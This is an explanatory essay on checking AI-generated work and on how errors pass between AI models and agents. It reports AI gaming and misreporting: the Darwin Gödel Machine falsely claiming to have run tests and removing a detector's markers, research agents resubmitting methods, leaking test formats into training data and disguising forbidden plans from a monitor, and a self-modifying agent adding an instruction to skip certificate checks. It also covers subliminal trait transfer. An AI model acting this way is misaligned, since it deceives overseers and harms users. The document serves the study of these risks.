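Someone still has to read the final statement of the classification and the definitions it uses, including those of the 26 groups that fit into no family. That is much less work than reading the proof, so proof checkers save a lot of human time, though they don't replace human judgement. But for most questions about what people want from an AI system, nobody has written a formal statement to check against.

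### The attack on HAWK

Cryptographers can often test an attack on a code by running it. In 2026 this let others confirm, within hours, an error that an AI model had found in a proposed US standard.

HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering it as a standard. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) announced on 14 May that HAWK had passed another 18 months of evaluation. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* says experts had reviewed it for two years over both completed rounds. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

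The attack uses a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. Earlier researchers had proved that finding such a symmetry efficiently would make an attack possible, but they hadn't settled whether it could be found efficiently for HAWK. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a secret key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break. Doubling the size of the keys would restore their original strength, but Green (2026) points out in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* that the case for HAWK depended on it being more efficient than the alternatives.

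The one researcher who supervised the work had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in this branch of cryptography, and mostly advised on project management, such as how the agents should keep track of ideas. Two agents examined the idea that succeeded. One wrongly rejected it as infeasible, but the other found a way to use it, and they agreed after exchanging messages. The model also wrote code that carried out the attack from start to finish, so there was no need to rely on the agents' agreement. The code runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK that HAWK's designers had published as a challenge.

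Anthropic made the attack public on 28 July. A cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours, according to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the announcement. Anthropic had sent them the attack in June, so they had at least four weeks to study it before then. This is still very quick compared with journal retractions, and the designers had no obvious way to dispute the attack, because a program could use it to recover keys.

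The comparison of 60 hours with two years is less fair, because two years is how long HAWK was open to review, and nobody knows how many hours experts spent trying to break it. NIST had also warned that a main challenge for HAWK was understanding its "relatively novel security assumptions" (quoted in Preuß Mattsson, 2026, *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*), so it was a promising target. But Green emphasises that the attack required no fundamentally new mathematics. It extended well-known tools that any expert could have picked up, so reviewers missed an attack they could have found.

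### Results that take longer to check than to find

Anthropic's second result in the same project concerns AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers often study shortened versions to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos found an attack on a seven-round version, and it is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack. But nobody can run it, because the attacker would first need the encryptions of $2^{105}$ chosen messages, far more than any real computer system could provide.

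The researchers therefore had to check the reasoning themselves. The model had taken about a week to find the attack, and two people needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. They weren't cryptographers, so experts might have been faster. The team was much more confident about an attack on a shortened version of another cipher, LEA, because an ordinary desktop computer can use it to recover a randomly chosen key in less than an hour. The same model produced both attacks, so the difference in confidence comes almost entirely from how each one could be checked.

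Anthropic says its researchers spent most of their time over several months on verification, and it expects verification to be a bottleneck for cryptographers generally. This matches the toy model of generations, in which development speeds up but reviewers still find errors at the same rate.

The AES work also began with a mistake that the agents did not correct on their own. They ended the first runs by reporting that there was nothing to find because so many people had already studied the cipher. No test contradicted this belief, so the researcher had to challenge it, replying that the models tended not to try problems they thought were impossible and needed a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its agents' instructions so that they searched for new ideas. The researcher had to intervene again later, when the agents pursued easy attacks and proposed switching to another cipher.

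On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced, reporting progress on 372 problems. A computer had checked some of the results but not others. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company published the manuscripts with a protocol for revisions. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

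Journals take far longer to retract papers, but they have to investigate and negotiate with authors. OpenAI controlled all the papers, and a wrong sign leaves little to dispute. One of the withdrawn manuscripts has the date 18 September in its file name, so the mistake may have gone unnoticed inside the company for almost three weeks.

The three withdrawn papers are 0.4% of the 722, but this shouldn't be taken as the error rate. For papers without a formal proof, the number withdrawn after one day mainly depends on how much people had managed to read. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that the papers are at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." Formalising the argument would have exposed the wrong sign before publication.

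### Asking a model to check its own answer

Most of the work people give to AI can't be checked with a proof checker or by seeing whether it breaks a code. The easiest substitute is to ask the model to review its answer and try again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that this often made the answers worse. GPT-4's score on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's score on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

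Over two rounds of reviewing its own mathematics answers, GPT-3.5 changed 7.6% of them from wrong to right and 8.8% from right to wrong. It could improve some answers, but it couldn't tell which ones needed changing. When the researchers told it which answers were wrong, so that it retried only those, its score rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Some earlier papers had reported successful self-correction after giving models this information, which amounts to an external check.

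The arithmetic is harder on accurate models than one might expect. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $f$ the chance that a review spoils a right answer and $g$ the chance that it repairs a wrong one. The share that is right after the review is

$$a' = a(1-f) + (1-a)\,g$$

This helps only if $g/f$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. A model that is right 60% of the time benefits if it is more than 1.5 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong. At 95%, it has to be more than 19 times as likely.

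Models have become much better at finding errors since 2023. Developers now train them to reason at length before they answer, and reward them when the final answer is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes a model whose score on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during such training. Its reasoning became longer, and it began to go back over earlier steps, although nobody had given it examples of this. Developers checked its answers against known correct ones during training, and the model continued to check its own work on new problems.

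*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives some evidence that earlier models could correct their own mistakes but often didn't. Tsui placed identical mistakes in a user's message and in a model's own partly finished answer. On average, the 14 models failed to correct 64.5% of the mistakes in their own answers, though they could correct the same ones in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced these failures by 89.3%. Tsui suspects that models get little practice in correcting themselves because ordinary training examples mostly show answers without mistakes.

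*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang (2025), tested a procedure for reviewing and revising proofs on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. A model wrote a proof, listed its flaws in a separate run, and then revised it, repeating the process until the proof passed several reviews in a row. This solved five of the six problems. Selecting the best of 32 attempts at each problem by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, earned only 31.6% of the marks. Because the same model wrote and reviewed the proofs, the result shows that review without an external check can work on difficult mathematics.

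A model is worse at finding errors in a proof when it writes and judges the proof in one go. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that their model tended to call its own proof correct in this setting, even when a separate checking model could easily find flaws. They trained the checker on proofs that human experts had graded. The checker could get a good score by giving a bad proof a low grade but inventing the flaws, so they had to train it with a second checker that examined its criticisms. The experts supplied human judgement near the start, through their grades, and the checkers then applied it much faster than the experts could have.

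Reliable self-correction is harder to establish where developers have few right answers to train on, as in alignment research. Letting a system's own scores decide which changes it keeps is also risky. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, cites a study from the same year showing that these scores can rise while the system's answers become less correct by an outside measure. Pu, Gao and colleagues add that if a system can also revise its evaluation criteria, a higher score may only mean that the system is measuring something else. The wrong sign in OpenAI's manuscripts shows that a model can solve open problems and still miss a simple mistake in its own work.

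### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

A different model could do the review, but this helps little if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. Developers already use AI reviewers in their own work, as Anthropic does for code.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Some of the extra agreement must come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But models from the same company or with the same design agreed more often. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when from different companies.

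*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), reports the same trend: models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. It also finds that models judging other models gave higher marks to those similar to themselves. If mistakes keep becoming more similar, adding a second AI reviewer may help least when both reviewers are among the most capable.

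Extra reviewers can add little if they tend to miss the same errors, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of errors. If the misses are independent, three reviewers together miss $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, so that all of them miss the same 5% of errors. Three reviewers then miss 5.01% of errors, and ten miss 5.00%. Adding more reviewers of the same kind achieves almost nothing after the second or third. Adding one check of a different kind that caught half of the errors in the blind spot would cut the total to about 2.5%.

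Human reviewers also share blind spots. Generations of group theorists trained on the same literature, and apparently none of them reported the flaw in the 1986 proof. The studies of AI models show that a panel of several models is weaker than its size suggests. They don't measure whether people's mistakes are more or less correlated than the models' mistakes, so they can't show that a panel of people would do better.

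Letting models discuss a question doesn't remove the problem. When Huang, Chen and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate school mathematics problems, the models got 83.2% right. A majority vote among the same number of separate answers got 85.3%.

### A million steps without an error

Voting can be extremely effective when mistakes are mostly independent. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested voting on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would usually make a mistake within the first few hundred moves.

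The researchers gave each move to a fresh run of a small model, which saw the current position and the strategy for solving the puzzle. They kept asking for answers to the same move until one answer was ahead by a fixed number of votes, $k$. Suppose there are two candidate answers and each vote is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The odds that the right answer wins are then

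$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{k}$$

At 99% accuracy each vote of the required lead multiplies the odds by 99, so small increases in $k$ make a very large difference.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Expected wrong moves in the puzzle | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | about 10,500 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically zero |
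| 3 votes | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

The model in the experiment was more than 99% accurate, and with a lead of three votes it completed the whole puzzle without an error. All the votes came from that model, and nobody had to correct a move.

The formula stops working if the model is usually wrong in particular positions. Suppose it is right 99% of the time on average, but only 40% of the time in one position out of every 100,000. In those positions, the right answer wins 23% of votes when the required lead is three and 16% when it is four, so requiring a larger lead makes the result worse. The puzzle would contain about ten such moves, and the chance of getting them all right with a required lead of four is less than one in ten million. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this risk by discarding answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format,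 because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong in a way that could affect several votes.

The experiment also used a task that splits into tiny steps, each with one right answer, and the model was told which strategy to follow. Much clerical and programming work may have this form, but deciding what a new AI system should aim for does not. If all the voters share a mistaken idea about that aim, a larger majority will make the mistake look more certain without correcting it.

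### Teams of agents

AI agents in a team usually use one another's results, so one agent's mistake can spread to the others' work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 combinations of models, team structures and tasks. Teams that simply pooled the results of agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times relative to a single agent. The figure was 4.4 times for teams in which a coordinating agent assigned the work and checked the results.

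A team of AI agents can amplify errors and still do better work than a single agent. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, teams with a coordinator scored 80.9% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the one before, every type of team scored 39% to 70% lower. Agents that divide such a task have to pass on incomplete information, and messaging each other takes effort that a single agent would put into the problem. So a developer can't assume that adding agents will add checking, even with a coordinator.

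These results are compatible with Zollman's simulations, in which scientists who shared less were more likely to find the truth. Zollman's scientists kept running experiments, which gave them a way to discover their mistakes. Agents that work separately on a report have no such way unless someone gives them one.

Google DeepMind simulated a mathematics conference with a hundred agents, and the system for giving credit had a fault that let agents earn it for empty proofs. The trick spread among them in about half an hour. Some agents complained, but nobody read their complaints. As with Horizon, noticing the error was not enough, but here there was also very little time to respond. Anyone who checked the complaints once a day would probably have read them after the trick had spread.

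## Experiments on errors passed from one AI model to the next

A mistake that spreads through a team of AI agents can pass to the next model if developers train that model on the agents' work. The third premise of the argument from speed is that AI systems pass errors on to their successors. Researchers have tested this for several kinds of error, and the results varied widely.

### A bell curve copied from itself

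Model collapse is the decline of models that learn from other models' output. The simplest example doesn't involve AI. Suppose a statistician measures the heights of $N$ people and fits a bell curve to them, described by its mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). She then draws $N$ new heights at random from the curve, fits a new curve only to those, and repeats the process.

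Each round loses a little variance. A sample's own mean is always in the middle of that sample, so the values are closer to it than to the mean of the curve they came from. On average, the fitted variance is the previous one multiplied by $(N-1)/N$, a standard result that Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, recover for the first round. After $k$ rounds the expected variance is

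$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2] = \left(\frac{N-1}{N}\right)^{k}\sigma_0^2$$

An engineering blog post, *Recursive Self-Improvement and the Problem of Drift*, runs this as a short program with $N = 60$ and 40 rounds. Since $(59/60)^{40}$ is about 0.51, roughly half the variance is left on average. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, falls to about 71% of its original value. As the curve narrows, rare cases disappear long before common ones. If the centre of the curve stayed in place, heights more than three original standard deviations above the mean would go from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 75,000.

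The centre also moves. Each fitted mean is slightly off, and the next round starts from it, so the errors add up. After 40 rounds, the centre is typically about 0.7 of the original standard deviation from where it started.

Statisticians often divide by $N-1$ instead of $N$ to remove the bias in the variance, but this doesn't prevent collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the expected variance then stays level while the variance in each run still shrinks to zero. Both can happen because a number multiplied by 0.5 in one round and 1.5 in the next ends up at 0.75 of its original value, even though the multipliers average 1. A few runs with very large variance keep the average level while most shrink. With $N = 60$, the median run loses about half its variance in 40 rounds.

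Collapse takes much longer with bigger samples, because each round loses only about $1/N$ of the variance, where $N$ is the sample size. The expected variance halves after 41 rounds with 60 people, but after almost 700,000 rounds with a million.

Keeping the original data makes an even bigger difference. If the statistician keeps her 60 measurements and adds each new batch to the pool, the expected variance never falls below $1 - 2/60$, or about 97%, however many rounds she runs. This follows from a bound that Turgeman and Tirer prove. If each batch also contains a fixed share of fresh measurements, however small, the fitted curve converges on the true one, even if she doesn't know which values are real. But when more than half of each batch is generated, convergence slows, and it becomes extremely slow as the real share approaches zero.

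### Language models trained on their own text

The best-known demonstration with language models is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned a small model from Meta (trained it further) on Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuned model then generated a dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next model, and so on.

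The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The first model scored 34. When later generations trained on none of the original articles, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the increase was minor. Later models mostly produced more of the text to which the first model gave a high probability, but they also began to produce some text that it would never have produced.

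Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that developers don't normally delete their data after each model. They trained series of small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, errors on real stories rose steadily, and by the eighth round one model wrote phrases like "how much she lovedk". When they added the new stories to the old ones instead, errors stayed level or fell. The larger dataset explained only part of the difference, because an equally large set of purely generated stories still led to decline, though more slowly.

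Their mathematical model, which fits a line to data instead of training a language model, shows why keeping the data works. If each round replaces the data, each adds the same amount of new error, so ten rounds give ten times the error of the first. If the data accumulate, the new error from round $i$ is diluted by everything already in the pool and contributes only about $1/i^2$ as much. Ten rounds then give about 1.55 times the first round's error, and the total never exceeds

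$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

Keeping the data didn't work perfectly everywhere. In an experiment with generated faces, errors still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for real training, partly because they mean different things by collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but another group disagreed because the error had stopped growing. Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic decline in the largest models, since developers keep old data, collect more and filter it better. They expect models to lose some rare material, though they can't say how much.

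According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), other researchers argue that accumulating data only delays collapse and that each round may need fresh real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) cites work suggesting that larger models amplify the problem. But *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on mixtures of up to 50% generated data and found that larger models could safely use more generated data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) notes that large-scale evidence from realistic training is still limited.

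The more optimistic view seems better supported, because the worst results come from experiments that discard the original data. Xie and Hu report that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible, but this is a problem mainly for a developer with no earlier data. Collapse also makes models worse at predicting real text, which developers routinely measure, so it should be easier to catch than an error that leaves performance unchanged.

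### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The fine-tuning data didn't include the instruction about owls, but afterwards the student named the owl as its favourite animal much more often.

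The teacher and student in these experiments started as the same model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers between different models, and they proved that, under certain conditions, a student with the same starting point becomes more like its teacher when it learns to imitate the teacher's output. Changing one part of a neural network affects many of its outputs, so an instruction about owls slightly changes the numbers that the teacher produces. A student with the same internal connections can learn to match those numbers by making a similar change, and so acquire the preference for owls.

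The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found it only when training a small add-on to the model, a common method called LoRA that takes less computing power, and not when adjusting the whole model. The paper concluded that the effect was a fragile side effect of LoRA. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with settings tuned for each size of add-on. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student model with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully adjusted student. But other techniques that limit how far a model moves from its starting point also strengthened transfer, so LoRA isn't the whole explanation. Training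 on more examples strengthened it too.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer in a small model even when they adjusted the whole model. To test whether teacher and student must share a starting point, they compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any of the controls, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points among them. When the two had different starting points and had seen their original training data in a different order, only 19% of students did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. So transfer can occur without a shared starting point, but it is usually far weaker. Exceptions included one increase of 61 points.

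If an AI builds its successor by further training the same model, the successor would therefore be much more exposed to this risk than one trained from scratch. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher scored each possible next word. Developers increasingly use this method to finish training their models.

Tests can easily miss an inherited trait. Nief and colleagues trained one student model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with an opening instruction that identified the student as ChatGPT. When tested with the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about animals. It did so in 13.0% of answers with no instruction and 0.9% with an instruction that named a different model. Feng and colleagues found that many students gave an irrelevant answer when asked for their favourite animal in one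 word, but still mentioned the teacher's favoured animal in stories and everyday answers.

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose a harmless preference in advance, so they knew what to look for. The experiments show that reading the training data isn't enough to rule out an inherited trait, but they are weaker evidence that models pass on serious misalignment in practice, where the data are far more varied and developers train successors in many other ways.

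### Agents that rewrite themselves

Some systems change their own programs over many rounds, which is closer to recursive self-improvement. In 2025, researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code but not the language model it uses. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, picks one to modify, tests the result on programming tasks and saves it if it works. Over 80 rounds, its score on a set of real software repairs rose from 20% to 50%.

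The agent sometimes reported that it had run tests on its code when it hadn't, so the researchers asked it to fix this and gave it a program that detected false reports. One version got a perfect score by cheating. It removed the markers that the detector relied on, although the researchers had told it not to change them. The agent could alter the evidence that the detector used, so the detector wasn't an external check. The researchers could trace what had happened because they had a record of every version.

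Pu and colleagues describe a clearer case of inheritance. In a system called Hyperagents, one agent modifies both a second agent and its own procedure for making improvements. Roesner and Kohno (2026) gave the system tasks on websites whose security certificates no outside authority had approved. The first agent responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks, which normally protect users from impostor websites. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks. They kept doing so after further rounds of improvement on a benchmark that left out the tasks with unapproved certificates.

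The clean benchmark didn't help, and removing the source of an error doesn't remove the error from systems that have already learned it. If the benchmark only measured whether the code worked, skipping a security check wouldn't have lowered the score, so nothing in later rounds would have favored removing the instruction.

One proposed safeguard is to measure how far a system has drifted after each round. SAHOO, which Sahoo and colleagues presented at a workshop of the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, halts the process when a drift score passes a threshold. The blog post with the bell-curve program also sketches this method, in which the system compares each new version with a fixed description of what it should do and keeps the last trusted version if the new one differs too much from that description.

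The fixed description is important because small changes can add up. If the threshold is 5 units and the system drifts by 1 unit a round, comparing it with the fixed description stops it in the sixth round, while comparing it with the previous version never stops it because each change is only 1 unit.

According to the same post, most of the useful gains in SAHOO's tests came in the first few rounds. After about five to eight rounds, further improvements came with greater losses in alignment. Systems could also get better at writing code while becoming less truthful, and factual accuracy was harder to keep stable than formal skills. If this holds more widely, stopping early would sacrifice little improvement. But a drift score can miss changes it doesn't measure, and the SAHOO tests don't establish that the same number of rounds would be safe for systems that train whole new models.

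### OpenAI's goblins

A training mistake at OpenAI caused a harmless habit that persisted through several released models, and the case is unusually well documented. In November 2025, soon after releasing GPT-5.1, the company investigated complaints that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed some odd mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include them in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the release and "gremlin" 52%. The company didn't consider this especially alarming at the time.

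The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found the cause. ChatGPT let users choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT's output. During training, OpenAI had used an automatic score to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins tended to score higher than other answers to the same problem.

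OpenAI had applied the score only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread to answers given without that personality. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for further training, so the habit could reinforce itself. OpenAI later found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

The company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after it first clearly saw the pattern. It also removed the faulty score and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to instruct the model in Codex, its coding tool, to avoid mentioning them. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* reports that *Wired*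 had written about this instruction before OpenAI explained where the goblins came from.

This is direct evidence for the third premise. It also shows how speed matters, because the repair came too late for a successor whose training had already begun. The error was unusually easy to find, since anyone could count the word "goblin". A slight tendency to flatter users or hide uncertainty could easily take longer to notice, because there is no single word to search for.

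However, similar mistakes in successive models don't prove that one model passed them to the next. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that the mistakes may have a common cause. GPT-5.5 could have learned the habit from examples that earlier models wrote, from the same faulty score, or from both, and OpenAI's account doesn't show which. In each case, the habit persisted because nobody had corrected the process that produced the models.

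### Automated repair of known failures

AI can also remove errors from other models, sometimes quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten known problems in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them and sharing the results. A separate program scored each trained model on three to five tests and rejected any method that clearly damaged its general abilities.

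For all ten problems, the agents' top-ranked method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers then applied methods chosen with the help of that test to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the methods still worked. In simulated conversations of one to five turns, designed to provoke bad behaviour, the treated models did better than the originals on almost every problem. When the agents aimed to improve the score on only one test instead of several, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

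The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could try a method, see its score and revise it, whereas the people submitted an idea and never saw a result. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they suggest that people choose the tests and refine the methods the agents find.

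In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65%. The version that Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the same ten problems. Even so, a weaker model reduced errors in a stronger one, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument from speed.

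The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method so that random variation might raise its score. In other attempts, an agent copied the format of the tests into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer wouldn't recognize it. None of these methods became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues point out that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

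The biggest limit is that people had already noticed and agreed on all ten errors and built tests for them, so the agents sped up only repair, the third stage of correction. The agents couldn't have started on the goblins until somebody noticed them. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the repairs survived extensive later training on other tasks. They expect slower progress on failures that appear only after days of work, because each experiment would take much longer.

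### Errors that grow, fade or go unnoticed

Errors grow when later rounds reward them or build on them without returning to the original data. The goblins multiplied because the scoring rewarded them, and the statistician's curve drifted because each round used the previous fit as its data. A simple change could stop the growth in each case, by correcting the score in the first and keeping the original measurements in the second.

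Errors fade when something outside the chain of models penalizes them. Real text penalizes mistakes in predicting text, and good tests penalize the problems that the automated researchers treated. With these checks, more rounds help because each gives another chance to remove the error. A short time between models is dangerous only if developers skip the checks to save time.

The errors most likely to persist are those that later rounds neither reward nor penalise, like the instruction to skip certificate checks. They can do damage without growing, because every successor that keeps one can expose more users to it. Subliminal traits may belong in this group too, since a test with the wrong opening instruction can miss them almost completely. But the standard experiments follow a trait through only one handover, from a teacher to a student. Xie and Hu call for research on whether such traits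 survive several handovers, and the argument from speed depends on the answer.

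## Reports from AI developers on who checks the work

A flaw can pass through several generations of models only if nobody catches it between one model and the next. At AI companies, people are still largely responsible for catching flaws, but AI now does much of the work they have to check. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026.

### How much of the work AI does

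As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. AI is also writing more of the code at other companies. Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generated half of the new code at Google.

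In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic compares the present with 2021 to 2025, which can't give exactly the same multiple because output had already begun to rise in 2025. The company warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since counting lines measures quantity, not quality.

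Employees gave a lower estimate. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller, partly because METR has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. In another case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. In both cases, people had already noticed the failures, and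 anyone could tell whether the failures had stopped.

Success is harder to judge when the engineer isn't sure what a right answer looks like. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, some of the sessions counted as successes contain errors that neither noticed.

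### Human review and Amdahl's law

Anthropic's engineers now spend less time typing code and more time directing and reviewing it, and the company says human review has become a new bottleneck. It explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole process gains when only part of it speeds up. If that part originally took a share $p$ of the time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

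$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a change to a program takes ten hours, eight to write and two to review. If AI makes the writing eight times as fast, writing takes one hour and review still takes two. The total falls from ten hours to three, so the process is only 3.3 times as fast. Even if the writing took no time, the two hours of review would limit the gain to a factor of five.

That calculation assumes that reviewers give each change as much attention as before, which may be impossible at eight times the volume. An engineer who used to spend eight hours of a 40-hour week on review would need 64 hours to review eight times as much code equally carefully. If review took more than an eighth of engineers' time in 2024, they can't give each line as much attention now, even if they do nothing else. In that case, either people check less thoroughly or something else does part of the checking.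 More mistakes won't necessarily get through, because some lines need little attention.

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before anyone can merge them. In the company's test on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat website. All of those bugs had passed the checks in place at the time, so the reviewer evidently catches some bugs that engineers miss.

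Catching a third may still be too little to make up for the extra code. If the number of bugs per line and the share that the old checks miss both stay the same, eight times as much code lets eight times as many bugs past those checks. If automated review then catches a third of them, about 5.3 times as many bugs get through as before. It would have to catch seven out of eight to keep the number from rising. The real increase is probably smaller, because the volume of code exaggerates how much more work the engineers are doing. But Anthropic's engineers wrote the code behind those past incidents, and Claude may be worse at finding mistakes in its own code.

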